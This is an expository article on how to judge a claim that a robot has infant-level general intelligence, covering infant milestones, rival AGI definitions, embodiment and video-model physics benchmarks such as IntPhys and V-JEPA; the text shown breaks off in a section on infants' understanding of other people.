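# Criteria for judging a robot system to have infant-level artificial general intelligence

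## What the claim means: infants, general intelligence and robots

A machine with infant-level artificial general intelligence can cope with the whole range of things a human baby copes with. Typically, a builder shows a robot that looks around, reaches for toys and improves with practice, and claims that it has an infant's general intelligence. The builder then describes the robot to a chatbot (a large language model that people use through conversation) and gets a reply that supports the claim. There is no accepted test that could settle whether the claim is true. Developmental psychologists test infants, roboticists test robots, and AI researchers have several rival tests of general intelligence, so anyone who wants criteria for this claim has to assemble them from all three fields.

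Most published claims are close to this one but do not fully match it. One builder's report on CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, describes an "AI/AGI robot brain" that "learns like a child". The report's only benchmark is transferring a cube with an arm and gripper. The builder's system succeeded 80 to 100% of the time, compared with 30 to 65% for a method from Stanford. Aupperlee (2023), announcing the RoboAgent system for Carnegie Mellon University, described its handling of objects as "on par with a toddler", which is an age comparison for one ability. The Tokyo company Integral AI announced the "world's first AGI-capable model" in December 2025, citing its system's ability to learn new skills by itself.

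The most explicit comparison with a child comes from the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, whose researchers built TongTong, a virtual little girl in a simulated world. *Framework, Prototype, Definition and Benchmark*, the abstract of a 2025 talk at the machine-learning conference ICLR, puts TongTong's intelligence at the level of a child aged three to four. Science and Technology Daily's *World's First General-purpose Intelligent Digital Person 'Tongtong'* (2024) reported the same rating. However, TongTong has no physical body, and the institute designed the test used for the rating.

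The chatbot's role also has a precedent in a claim about software. *Artificial General Intelligence*, a personal essay on the web, describes how its writer gave ChatGPT a research paper that claimed AGI, and ChatGPT answered that the paper fell short of proof. The writer then had ChatGPT list what would count as proof, used GPT again to power an environment for testing the list's nine dimensions, and reported groundbreaking results.

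### Infants and robot systems

An infant is a child from birth to about two years, before speech becomes fluent. TongTong's supposed age is well above this range. Psychologists and paediatricians track development in this period by milestones, which are abilities that most children show by a known age. The ages below are approximate, and healthy children reach the same milestone weeks or months apart.

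| Age | Body and objects | People and communication |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Lifts the head when lying on the stomach; follows moving things with the eyes | Smiles back at people; coos |
| 6 months | Reaches for toys and grasps them; rolls over | Knows familiar faces; laughs; takes turns making sounds |
| 9 months | Sits without support; often crawls; begins to search for a toy that someone has hidden | Responds to its name; may be wary of strangers |
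| 12 months | Pulls itself up to stand; walks along furniture; picks up crumbs between finger and thumb | Waves; often begins to point; may say a first word |
| 18 months | Walks alone; scribbles; tries to use a spoon | Points to show things; copies chores; says a few words |
| 24 months | Runs; kicks a ball; stacks blocks | Joins two words; follows simple instructions; helps adults |

"Infant-level" means very little without an age in months, because infants' abilities change a lot within the first year. *Alternative Essences of Intelligence* (Brooks, Breazeal and colleagues, 1998) cites an experiment by the psychologist Adele Diamond in which infants had to get a toy out of a transparent box with one open side. Between 5 and 12 months, they went through several distinct phases, reaching in more sophisticated ways in the later ones. A robot that reaches like a 12-month-old has therefore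 achieved something different from one that reaches like a 5-month-old.

*Bootstrapping Developmental AIs* (Stefik and Price, 2023) illustrates the end of the period with a fictional scene that resembles behaviour psychologists have filmed. A toddler who could barely see or move 24 months earlier is building a tower of blocks when he sees his father at a closet door, struggling to hold an armful of wrapped presents. The boy runs over and opens the door. To do the same, a machine would have to recognise that the father wants to put the presents in the closet, that he needs both hands to hold them, and that some will fall if he reaches for the handle. It would also have to realise that it could help, and then cross the room and open the door.

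A robot system is a body with sensors and motors, together with all the software and human help that controls it. The definition is broad because these parts can be hard to separate. For the same reason, and because developers often don't disclose how their systems work, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind framework, that evaluators judge an AI system as a whole, including its built-in tools. They acknowledge that this is a bit like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. A robot may get similar help from a person. If an off-camera operator steers the arm or picks the next task, the operator is part of the system and partly responsible for its success.

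### A standard for adults

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means an AI system with the breadth of human cognitive ability. Most people who have defined it had adult humans in mind. OpenAI's charter, quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition doesn't fit infants, who do no such work.

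The most detailed of the recent definitions sets an adult standard. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires an AI to match or exceed the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It uses ten domains of ability from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists derived from about a century of test results. Each domain counts for a tenth of the total score, and 100% is AGI. Reading and writing make up one domain and mathematics another, so an infant would lose a fifth of the score on those two alone. The general-knowledge questions include the aims of the Congress of Vienna and the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule. An easier one is what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete. A 12-month-old who has dropped many things may have some idea, but the question is in words and must be answered in words.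 GPT-4, a 2023 language model, scored 27% in the paper and would almost certainly score higher than any infant.

They also leave out motor skill and touch, because they want to measure the mind and not its motors and sensors. That is defensible for a test of chatbots, but a test of infant-level intelligence in robots would then omit much of what an infant learns in its first two years and most of what a robot has to demonstrate.

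Burnell and colleagues' framework covers ten faculties, including perception, attention, learning, memory and social cognition, and counts motor movement as one of the outputs a system can generate. An infant has at least the beginnings of most of these. But the framework scores a system by the percentage of a human sample that the system outperforms, and the sample consists of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Burnell and colleagues chose this sample because, they say, real-world situations call for knowledge and abilities that people usually develop fully only as adults, often through schooling. An infant would therefore score at or near the bottom for nearly every faculty.

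An older description of AGI leaves more room for an infant-level system. Burnell and colleagues recall that Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested the term in 2001 as the title of a book that Ben Goertzel was preparing. The book describes AGI partly as the ability to master kinds of problem that were unknown to the system when it was built. That fits a baby fairly well, but the same passage also requires "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control", which does not fit a baby well.

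The one real exception to the adult standard is *The Tong Test* (Peng, Han and colleagues, 2024), the article behind TongTong's rating. It sets out five levels for each of five abilities (vision, language, cognition and reasoning, motor skills, and learning), based partly on the milestones of infant development. It adds five levels of values, which a tester would infer from what an agent does unprompted, such as whether it moves a cup away from the edge of a table. Because the ability levels also draw on the judgement of AI experts and a review of how AI itself has developed, a level doesn't translate directly into an age.

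"Infant-level AGI" is therefore an odd phrase. It is nearly a contradiction under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, because AGI means a score of 100% and an infant scores close to zero. The sensible fix is to keep "general" but compare the system with infants instead of adults, so that the phrase means a system with the same breadth as infants of a stated age, across the things they can do or learn. A builder could seriously mean this, and it would be hard to achieve. But it would not have the consequences that make people worried or excited about AGI. A system could have the general intelligence of a 12-month-old and be unable to read a label, follow a recipe or do an hour's paid work, so a builder who calls it "AGI" is likely to mislead people.

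### What it can do now, or how it learns

The claim that a robot has infant-level general intelligence can mean that it learns the way infants do or that it is as capable as an infant, and builders switch between the two meanings. In announcing RoboAgent, Aupperlee says both that the way babies learn inspired the method and that the resulting skill is on par with a toddler's. Either claim could be true without the other.

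On the performance reading, the claim means that the robot now does what infants of a stated age do. This reading is attractive because researchers can test the claim without knowing how the robot does it. For example, they can give 9-month-olds and the robot the same hidden-toy task and use the infants' results as the baseline the robot has to match. Burnell and colleagues also judge AGI by what a system accomplishes and leave the mechanism open.

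Reaching a milestone is weaker evidence of general ability in a machine than in a child. When a 9-month-old searches under a cloth for a toy, a psychologist can infer much else about the child, because in children these abilities tend to develop together. An engineer can program a robot to search under a cloth without giving it any other ability. Adding more milestones helps only up to a point. Peng and colleagues ask why a hundred and first task would make a system general if the first hundred did not. Taken strictly, this argument would rule out every test that anyone could finish, and they accept that a tester must settle for a finite sample. The argument is still a good reason not to rely on a list that the builder knows in advance. A tester needs a sample of tasks from across infant life, including some that the builder has never seen.

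On the learning reading, the claim means that the robot acquires new abilities as infants do, mostly from its own interactions with the world. How it learns matters more than the level it has reached on a given day. This is arguably closer to what impresses people about babies, whose abilities at any one moment are modest. Researchers in the field have also tended to favour this reading. Guerin (2011), in *Learning like a baby*, surveyed programs that start with minimal innate knowledge, form their own abstractions from sensor data and learn common sense. He left out projects that begin by coding in what a three-year-old knows, because a three-year-old has already done much of the difficult learning.

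That rule would exclude many present-day robots, whose software is pretrained, meaning trained on a large body of data before the robot has to act in the world. Whether it should exclude them is less clear, since evolution also gives infants a head start. "As infants do" is also ambiguous. It could mean learning from the same amount of experience, in the same order, or by the same brain mechanism, which psychologists don't yet know. Learning also takes longer to assess than performance, which an observer can judge in an afternoon, because someone has to return in a month to see what has changed.

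One objection to both readings is that we may call a baby generally intelligent mainly because of what it will become. Tan and Jaiswal (2023) suggest this in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment* when they write that most people would grant the average child general intelligence, or would at least expect it to grow into an adult who has it. That expectation is a very safe forecast for a human child, because billions of earlier children have grown into such adults. No robot has a comparable record. If a robot matches a 9-month-old today, that is no reason to think it will match an 18-month-old nine months from now, and it may well not improve until its builders rewrite it.

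A 9-month-old is already learning about objects, people and its own limbs within the same morning, so an infant's breadth is partly a fact about the present. Some of the forecast about a robot's development can also be tested, by leaving the robot running for several months without new software and seeing whether it gains abilities that nobody put in. But the assumption that an infant will eventually become an adult can't carry over to the robot. The word "infant" implies it whether the builder intends it or not, and this is probably the most misleading thing about the claim.

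### Whether general intelligence needs a body

Hendrycks and colleagues' decision to leave out motor skill is part of a longer-running dispute over whether general intelligence requires a body. Tan and Jaiswal hold that an AI system cannot reach AGI without embodiment, by which they mean engagement with an environment through sensing and movement. They argue that a system can't plan a feasible path across a building unless it knows what is feasible for its own body, which depends on things like the height of the doorways and the load the floor will bear. A child-sized robot and a truck-sized one would need different plans for the same goal. They also argue that language is only one interpretation of the world, and a limited one. For example, every explanation of whether a banana is ripe enough to eat ultimately rests on people having eaten bananas of about that shade without harm.

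They consider the obvious objection that learning, planning and reasoning are AGI while navigation and motor control are merely robotics. They answer that the same method could also strip away vision and language, leaving only abstract reasoning, and that decades of early AI research showed how badly this oversimplifies. This is a fair criticism of anyone who removes each difficult ability from the definition in turn. It shows that the line between AGI and robotics is hard to draw, but it doesn't quite show that a body is necessary.

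Tan and Jaiswal's other thesis is that, because no accepted test for AGI exists, most discerning researchers will not believe in one until it has controlled a robot in live, uncontrolled conditions for an extended period. They base this partly on language models' poor common sense. That evidence is now dated, since Hendrycks and colleagues gave even GPT-4 full marks for common sense. Tan and Jaiswal could answer that those questions were in text, and that their argument was not about common sense in text.

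On the other side, Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports a commentary in *Nature* in which the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks and two colleagues conclude that, by reasonable standards, generally intelligent artificial systems already exist. Today's best-known AI systems are chatbots without bodies, so if the conclusion covers them, general intelligence does not require a body. The history of AGI definitions gives some reason to doubt this. Scientific American reports the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell's view that common definitions lost their connection with the physical world once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to manipulate objects. Folding laundry and turning doorknobs were dropped because they were hard for machines, which is a poor reason to think they take no intelligence.

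Researchers who require a body disagree about whether a virtual one is enough. Peng and colleagues accept a virtual body in a virtual room, and their test runs in simulation, partly to control costs. Tan and Jaiswal's definition also allows virtual environments, but they think a demonstration would have to happen in the real world to convince people. TongTong would meet a requirement for a virtual body but not one for a real-world demonstration.

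This dispute matters less for a robot with an infant's intelligence, because the claim is about a machine that has a body. Psychologists can study an infant's mind only through its body, by watching where it looks, what it reaches for and where it crawls, and half of the milestones in the table can't be tested without one. But understanding is separate from control of a body. Children with severe physical impairments can grow up with their intelligence intact, and a robot with a bad gripper may know where a toy is even if it can't pick it up. A tester should score understanding and physical control separately, to avoid mistaking clumsiness for a lack of understanding or dexterity for understanding.

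### From Turing's child machine to the Toddler Barrier

The idea of building a baby first is about as old as AI, and Alan Turing proposed it in 1950. By Guerin's account, Turing estimated that programming an adult mind might take 60 programmers 50 years, and thought it might be quicker to program a newborn's mind and then educate it. Proudfoot (2017), in *Child machines*, quotes his proposal to give a machine "the best sense organs that money can buy" and teach it to understand and speak English. The approach got little attention until the late 1980s, when Gary Drescher wrote a simulated baby with a hand, an eye and a mouth in a world of 7 by 7 squares. It learned predictions, each made of a context, an action and a result. For example, when its hand was in front of its mouth, moving the hand backwards should bring it to the mouth. It also learned to keep track of whether grabbing at a certain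 object had worked recently, which Guerin regards as roughly like having the concept of an object. The method was far too inefficient to use in a larger world.

In the 1990s Rodney Brooks's group at MIT built Cog, a humanoid robot from the waist up with 21 degrees of freedom (independent ways of moving), and meant it to build new skills on old ones as infants do. Cog learned to point at what it saw by reusing a map it had already learned for moving its eyes, and it learned to turn its head towards sounds by using vision to guide the learning. In 1998 Brooks and colleagues wrote that they were only beginning to combine these abilities. In the following decade a European consortium built iCub, a humanoid the size of a small child, and made the design open so that many laboratories could study learning on the same body. None of this work produced a robot with the abilities of a two-year-old.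 Stefik and Price observed in 2023 that projects in developmental robotics have typically stopped before what they call the Toddler Barrier, the stage at about 24 months just before speech becomes fluent. Robots that run on large pretrained models start out with human language and images instead of having to work up to them.

### Five criteria

Brooks and colleagues ended their list of open problems by asking what would be good measures of performance for systems that develop, interact socially and have a physical connection with the world. The field still has no accepted measure. Brooks and colleagues' own themes of development, social interaction, embodiment and integration are a reasonable starting point. The abilities that Peng and colleagues list overlap with these themes, except for language, which infants have little of. Research on infants adds knowledge of objects. Together these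 sources suggest five criteria for a robot system, though someone else might divide the criteria differently.

1. It knows about objects, for example that a toy under a cloth is still there.
2. It understands other people well enough to tell what someone is trying to do, and to attend to what they are attending to.
3. It controls a body, which includes reaching, moving about and handling things that it has not met before.
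4. It learns from little experience and goes on learning when nobody has set it a task. This is the learning reading in a form that a tester can check.
5. It does all of this as one system. Four specialised programs that each pass one of the other criteria would be four good pieces of engineering, and the word "general" would apply to none of them.

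## Knowledge of objects: tests built on infants' surprise

A 5-month-old can't say whether it thinks a hidden toy still exists, and few infants that age will search for one, so psychologists measure how long infants look. In the violation-of-expectation method, an experimenter shows an infant a possible event and a similar impossible one. If infants look longer at the impossible event, the experimenter infers that they expected something else. AI researchers have adapted the method for software that processes video, which makes this the easiest criterion on which to compare infants and machines, although the comparison is rougher than the published scores suggest.

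### The screen and the box

In 1985 Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman published the best-known study of this kind, *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*. Each infant sat in front of a small stage with a screen hinged to its floor. The experiment went like this:

1. During familiarisation, the screen swung up and over through a half circle, like a drawbridge, and back again. The experimenters repeated this until the infant had largely lost interest.
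2. An experimenter then put a box behind the screen, in its path. The infant could see the box until the rising screen hid it.
3. In the possible event, the screen swung back until it met the box, stopped and returned.
4. In the impossible event, the screen swung through the full half circle as if nothing were in the way. An experimenter had secretly moved the box.
5. Observers timed how long the infant looked at each event before turning away.

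On average, the infants looked longer at the impossible event. To expect the screen to stop, an infant would have to represent the box as still there when out of sight and expect that one solid object can't pass through another. Baillargeon and her colleagues concluded that 5-month-olds do both.

Psychologists have since used the method to test infants' knowledge of many principles about objects. The ages below come from *IntPhys 2019* (Riochet, Ynocente Castro and colleagues, 2018) and the Allen Institute for AI's web page *Benchmarking Progress to Infant-Level Physical Reasoning in AI*. Both teams turned the infant studies into tests for AI.

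| Principle | Example of an impossible event | Approximate age of success |
|---|---|---|
| Permanence | An object vanishes while a screen hides it | 2 to 4 months |
| Continuity | An object passes behind two separate screens without appearing in the gap | 2.5 months |
| Solidity | A toy car rolls through a box in its path | 3.5 to 4.5 months |
| Gravity | An object floats with nothing under it | 4.5 months, or 8 to 10 months |
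| Support | An object stays up after someone pushes it off a platform | 6 months |
| Inertia | A rolling ball changes direction by itself | 8 to 10 months |
| Shape constancy | A rigid object changes shape | 10 to 12 months |

AI2 lists an earlier age for gravity than Riochet and colleagues do, probably because "gravity" covers events of different difficulty. A builder who says that a robot understands gravity like an infant therefore needs to name the event as well as the age.

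Because some of these ages are so early, Spelke and others have proposed that humans have core knowledge, a small set of innate or early-developing systems for representing objects, space, number and other agents. Work on video models has reopened the question of whether a machine needs anything similar.

### Whether longer looking means surprise

Infants look longer at events for many reasons, such as novelty or more movement. The 1985 design controls for novelty quite well, because the infants had already watched the full swing until it bored them. If novelty were driving their attention, they should have looked longer at the shorter swing.

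Movement is a harder problem, since the screen travels further in the impossible event than in the possible one. Baillargeon controlled for this by also testing infants with no box in the screen's path, and they showed no preference for the full swing. But in 1999 Susan Rivera, Ann Wakeley and Jonas Langer left out the familiarisation and found that infants of about 5 months preferred the full swing whether or not a box was there. They concluded that the infants just liked more movement. Both results could be right if familiarisation makes the full swing dull enough to cancel out the appeal of its extra movement, but the original finding would then depend on the two effects being fairly closely matched.

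A better reply is to run experiments in which the impossible event contains no extra movement. In 1991 Baillargeon and Julie DeVos had 3.5-month-olds watch a short or a tall carrot slide behind a screen with a window cut in its upper half. Neither carrot appeared in the window, although the tall one should have been visible there as it passed. The infants looked longer at the event with the tall carrot.

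Finer measurements can also detect sensitivities that total looking time misses. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (Xu and Cai, 2026) describes a 2016 study that did this by measuring infants' looking at particular regions of a scene, and a 2012 study that did something similar by tracking pupil size from moment to moment. It is fairly safe to say that infants of 4 or 5 months have some expectations about hidden objects, because the evidence comes from enough different set-ups. It is less clear how rich those expectations are, and a single looking-time result shouldn't carry much weight.

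### From looking time to a surprise score

A video model has no gaze to measure, so researchers use its prediction error. The model watches the first part of a clip and predicts what comes next. The researchers then compare the prediction with what the clip shows, and the size of the mismatch is the surprise score. ("Surprise" here is only a name for the number.) Some models predict the pixels of the coming frames. Others predict a representation, which is a long list of numbers that summarises what is in the frames. For a model of that kind, the surprise at time *t* is

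$$S_t = \lVert \hat{z}_t - z_t \rVert_1$$

where $\hat{z}_t$ is the predicted representation of the next stretch of video and $z_t$ is the representation computed from the real frames. The bars mean that one takes the difference between each pair of numbers, ignores the minus signs and adds up the results. Averaging $S_t$ over the clip gives one score $S$ for the whole video.

Clips differ a lot in how hard they are to predict, so researchers use matched pairs. The two videos are as alike as possible, except that one contains an impossible event. The model passes a pair if the impossible video gets the higher score, and its accuracy over *N* pairs is

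$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[S(\text{impossible}_i) > S(\text{possible}_i)\big]$$

where the bracketed term counts as 1 when the inequality holds and 0 when it doesn't. A model that produced scores at random would pass half the pairs, so chance is 50%. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Pair | Possible video | Impossible video | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
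| Ball behind a screen | 0.42 | 0.51 | Pass |
| Cup on a table | 0.60 | 0.58 | Fail |
| Toy car and wall | 0.35 | 0.36 | Pass |
| Block in mid-air | 0.47 | 0.55 | Pass |

The accuracy is three out of four, or 75%. Random guessing would get at least three out of four right about 31% of the time, which is why real benchmarks use hundreds of pairs. The example also shows that pairs are much easier to judge than single videos. The ordinary cup scores higher than every impossible event in the table, so no cut-off would separate the possible videos from the impossible ones. A robot in a kitchen sees each event only once and never has a matched pair to compare.

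### Early benchmarks: IntPhys and InfLevel

Riochet and colleagues' benchmark, IntPhys, tests permanence, shape constancy and continuity in simulated scenes. Its videos come in matched sets of four. In a typical set, a screen rises in front of one or two objects, then drops to reveal one or two objects. The video is possible if the number stays the same and impossible if it changes. The possible and impossible videos contain the same frames in different combinations, so a model can't pass by spotting something odd in a single image.

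Riochet and colleagues trained two simple neural networks on 21 hours of videos showing only possible events. When an object appeared or vanished in plain view, the better network picked out the impossible videos with an error rate of 7%. When the change happened behind the screen, its error rate was 52%, no better than guessing. The network had a short memory and no apparent grasp of hidden objects, the ability being tested. Adults rating videos one at a time made more errors than one might expect, missing 18% of the visible changes in the permanence videos and 30% of the hidden ones.

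InfLevel, from AI2 and developmental psychologists including Baillargeon, is closer to the infant studies. Part of it is video that the team filmed in an infant laboratory, with real hands, cups and toys. *Is AI smarter than an infant?*, by Weihs and Kembhavi, describes a typical set. A person shows whether a cup has a bottom, then drops a pen into it. The pen should stay in the cup if there is a bottom and fall through if there isn't. AI2 doesn't allow any training on InfLevel, because the results would then show what a model can learn from the test. Infants get no training for the test either.

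Weihs, Yuile and colleagues (2022) ran 60 experiments and found that popular vision systems performed at or near chance on tests of continuity, solidity and gravity, while adults scored close to 100%. Some models often gave the impossible event a lower surprise score than the possible one.

### V-JEPA and the argument about core knowledge

The first strong result from a general-purpose model came in 2025, from Meta's V-JEPA. The model learns from videos with large blocks hidden, by predicting the representation of the missing parts. Its training includes no labels for objects. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) reports V-JEPA's scores on the pairwise test without any further training: 98% on IntPhys, 66% on GRASP (a larger set of simulated videos) and 62% on the filmed part of InfLevel.

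Untrained networks with random settings scored 58% on GRASP's support videos. Because these networks had no training, the videos must contain some giveaway unrelated to physics. More people should use this baseline. V-JEPA scored far higher on the same videos, at 98%, but on solidity and collisions it did not beat the untrained networks by a statistically reliable margin. Infants respond to solidity violations by about 4 months.

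Limited memory may explain part of the weakness on InfLevel. V-JEPA handles clips of about three or four seconds, and in the gravity and solidity videos, only an earlier shot shows whether the cup has a bottom. Garrido and colleagues also chose, for each principle, the length of preceding video that gave the best score. This favors the model because, as they point out, nobody tells an infant which principle the experimenter is testing. They report that using one fixed length lowered V-JEPA's scores only slightly.

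Garrido and colleagues take the results as a challenge to core knowledge, since V-JEPA learned about objects from ordinary video without a built-in concept of an object. A version trained on only 128 hours of distinct footage, repeated many times, still passed more than 70% of IntPhys pairs for every principle. If this result holds up, a learner doesn't need built-in knowledge of objects to pass such tests. Infants may still learn differently, and a 4-month-old has done a great deal besides watching. The source of the knowledge matters only if a builder's claim is read as a claim about learning.

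### IntPhys 2 and the results of 2026

A few months later, several of the same researchers published a harder test, *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025). It has 1,416 photorealistic videos with shadows, cluttered backgrounds and, in many cases, a moving camera. Objects go out of sight for longer than in earlier benchmarks, sometimes because the camera turns away and back, as a person would. The test covers permanence, continuity, solidity and immutability (objects keep their shape and structure). It also has a held-out set of 344 videos whose answers are private, so the only way to get a score on that set is to submit a model's answers to Meta's *Leaderboard*.

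| | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% | 54.7% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% | 56.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4% | 55.6% | 56.1% |
| GPT-4o | no score | 53.8% | 53.2% |
| Human raters | no score | 96.4% | 92.4% |

The models' main-set figures are the best of several runs, often about a dozen, so they overstate typical performance. Gemini and GPT-4o, which can answer questions about video, were asked whether an event was plausible. The human figures are based on majority votes among three people who rated each video alone.

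V-JEPA's fall from 98% to 54% is the most informative result in this line of work. Both sets of events test mostly the same principles, and people find both easy to understand. A system that knew that objects persist should cope with a moving camera and a busy background, as an infant does whenever someone carries it through a room.

One possible explanation is that internet video is the wrong thing to learn from. Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, tested this by training V-JEPA on video from head cameras worn by young children. It scored 50% on IntPhys 2, which is chance level. The three other models they tested, including V-JEPA 2 with more than a million hours of training video, scored 52 to 54%. Su, LeGris and colleagues suggest that models may also need a record of the viewer's own movements and actions. That is plausible,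 but they did not test it, and they acknowledge that their 472 hours of recordings are far less than a child sees.

Results from 2026 are somewhat better but don't close the gap. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports accuracies of roughly 55 to 68% on the four principles of IntPhys 2, for models that include video generators. Researchers obtained these figures with probes, small classifiers trained to read an answer from a model's internal representation. A probe can find information the model doesn't use, so its score doesn't measure surprise, and AI2's rule against training would exclude it. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PhysMRV*, also conclude from IntPhys 2 and similar tests that models that answer questions about video remain substantially below human level.

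Video generators do badly on a stricter test. *The Flip Test* (2026) gives a generator two nearly identical opening frames that should lead to opposite outcomes, and counts the pair as correct only if both generated videos end the right way. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. No model scored above 5.3% on simulated scenes, and the best score on real scenes was 31.3%. Generators may score far below chance because they tend to produce the same ending for both frames, which makes one of the two videos wrong.

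*Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favourable comparison with people in 2026. V-JEPA 2 with a trained probe correctly predicted whether two objects in a simulated scene would touch 73.2% of the time, and people did so 74.2% of the time. But the model's majority answer differed from the human majority answer on 26.4% of the scenes, while two random halves of the human group differed on 4.8%. The model was better than people at scenes of linked objects and about 10 percentage points worse at falling dominoes. It seems to have reached a similar score using a different strategy, which makes it hard to predict how it would do on anything new.

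As of late 2026, video models can match adults on some physics tasks after training on labelled examples, but they still do far worse than adults when objects are hidden in realistic scenes. The papers above mostly test open research models, so the strongest commercial systems may do better.

None of these scores compares a model with infants, however. The human raters were adults, and infant studies don't produce percentages of this kind. They show that a group of infants looked longer on average at one event than at another, and some infants in almost any such group do the opposite. Infants' looking times might conceivably yield a score no higher than 57% on IntPhys 2. To find out, someone would have to show infants and a model the same videos and analyse both in the same way. Until then, there is good evidence that the models are below adult level. It is a reasonable guess that they are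 also below infant level, based mostly on their poor results on the simple events in InfLevel.

### What else can raise a surprise score

The old dispute about infants and the swinging screen applies almost unchanged to machines. A machine's prediction error rises when an event is impossible, but it may also rise when something moves unusually or is hard to predict.

Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, tested this with scenes in which a ball fell towards either a solid platform or an opening, then either stopped at platform height or kept falling. The ball should stop only if there is a platform. V-JEPA 2's average prediction error was higher when the ball stopped, both with a platform and with an opening. The model would therefore have seemed to understand gravity if the benchmark had used only openings, and to expect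 balls to fall through solid platforms if it had used only platforms. The simplest explanation is that stopping was harder for the model to predict, whatever was beneath the ball.

They also tested whether the model could judge single events against a fixed cut-off, as a robot would have to. They set the cut-off on separate scenes and then applied it to new ones. The model wrongly flagged about 69% of the lawful clips, including every clip of a ball landing normally on a platform. In another experiment, with a smaller version of the model, a still image repeated over and over got a higher average error than the original moving video, even though a scene in which nothing happens should not be surprising.

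*Critically Evaluating Physical Reasoning in Computational Models* (Hu, Kanwisher and Pramod, 2026) tested V-JEPA on videos that were mirrored left to right, turned upside down or played backwards. All three changes preserve the low-level statistics of motion. Mirroring also leaves the physics intact, while the other two changes break it wherever gravity or momentum is involved. On GRASP, V-JEPA's surprise rose for the upside-down and reversed videos but not for the mirrored ones, as it should. On IntPhys, the pattern was the wrong way round, with higher surprise for the mirrored videos. This casts some doubt on V-JEPA's most impressive score, 98% on IntPhys.

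A model can also pass a pair for reasons unrelated to the impossible event. Xu and Cai marked where and when each violation becomes visible, and compared the model's surprise there with its surprise over the whole video. This is like checking which part of the stage an infant is looking at. For an early training stage of one small model, the two measures disagreed on 28.7% of 150 pairs. The model passed 66 pairs by the usual whole-video score, but in 19 of them its error at the violation was no higher for the impossible video than for the possible one. Those 19 passes look like luck or a side effect. Averaging over the rest of the video could also hide a correct response at the violation.

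The remedy in both fields is a good set of controls. *LeWorldModel* (2026), a paper about a model that predicts the results of actions in simple simulated tasks, reports that the model's surprise rises when an object teleports, as one would hope. But Hristov and colleagues found that changes of colour can also raise the error of models of this type, including this one. If a builder shows that a robot's prediction error jumps when a toy vanishes, a tester should also check what happens when a person picks the toy up in plain view and when someone switches on a lamp. If the error jumps just as much in those cases, the original result is little evidence that the robot knows that objects persist.

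### Watching and acting

Even if a robot's video model passes every test above, with all the controls, it would still be unclear whether the robot uses what the model has learned. Riochet and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their benchmark. They compare it to unit testing in software, where a programmer checks one component at a time, and note that a system could have superb physical understanding and still fail to connect it with language. A robot could likewise fail to use that understanding to control its arm.

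Infants look longer at impossible events with hidden objects at 3 to 5 months, but they don't begin to search for a toy under a cloth until about 8 or 9 months. Psychologists disagree about the reason. Younger infants may be unable to plan the two movements, lifting the cloth and then grasping the toy, or their memory of the toy may be strong enough to affect where they look but too weak to guide a reach. Either way, a robot that only matched 4-month-olds' looking would lack an ability that 9-month-olds have.

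In a robot the gap can be wider, because the model that predicts video and the controller that moves the arm may be separate programs, and the controller may never use the model's predictions. V-JEPA had no way to take an action into account, and Garrido and colleagues describe it as predicting the future only as an observer. The models that Hristov and colleagues tested with actions are closer to what a robot needs, since their prediction error rose when they were given the wrong action.

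Success in handling objects is equally poor evidence of knowledge about hidden ones, because a robot can pick up a cup in full view without knowing anything about cups that are out of sight. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that robots planning with V-JEPA 2 succeeded 65 to 80% of the time at tasks such as grasping a cup or picking up and placing objects. The same model scored 57.5% on IntPhys 2.

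So the criterion needs a test in which the robot can succeed only by acting on what it knows about an object it can't see. The simplest is the task given to 9-month-olds. A tester hides a toy under one of two identical cloths while the robot watches, waits a few seconds, and records which cloth the robot lifts. The tester needs to run many trials and choose the side at random, because a robot following a fixed script would still find the toy half the time on average. If the builder cooperates, the tester can then disable the software that makes the predictions and repeat the trials. If the robot finds the toy just as often, it was not relying on those predictions, even if it scored well on tests of surprise.

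## Understanding of other people: goals, preferences and shared attention

Psychologists also use looking times to study what infants expect of people. In the best-known experiment, which Amanda Woodward published in 1998, infants of 5 and 9 months watched a hand reach several times for a ball on the left rather than a bear on the right. Woodward then swapped the toys. The infants looked longer when the hand reached left again, now for the bear, than when it reached right for the ball. Apparently they had understood the earlier reaches as attempts to get the ball. Nine-month-olds did not show this pattern when a rod touched the toys instead of a hand, so the swap alone can't explain it.

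Researchers have since found several related expectations. Most of the ages below come from studies cited in *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021), and the age for gaze comes from *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* (2025).

| What infants grasp | Example | Age in months |
|---|---|---|
| Where someone is looking | They follow another person's gaze, at first from the direction of the head and later from the eyes | From 3 to 6 |
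| Actions have goals | A hand that kept reaching for the ball will reach for it in a new place | 5 to 9 |
| Agents take efficient paths | A circle that jumped over a wall to reach another circle will go straight once the wall is gone | 6 to 12 |
| Preferences belong to individuals | One actor's favourite toy need not be another actor's | 9 to 13 |
| Effort shows how much someone wants a thing | An agent prefers the object it works harder to reach | 10 |
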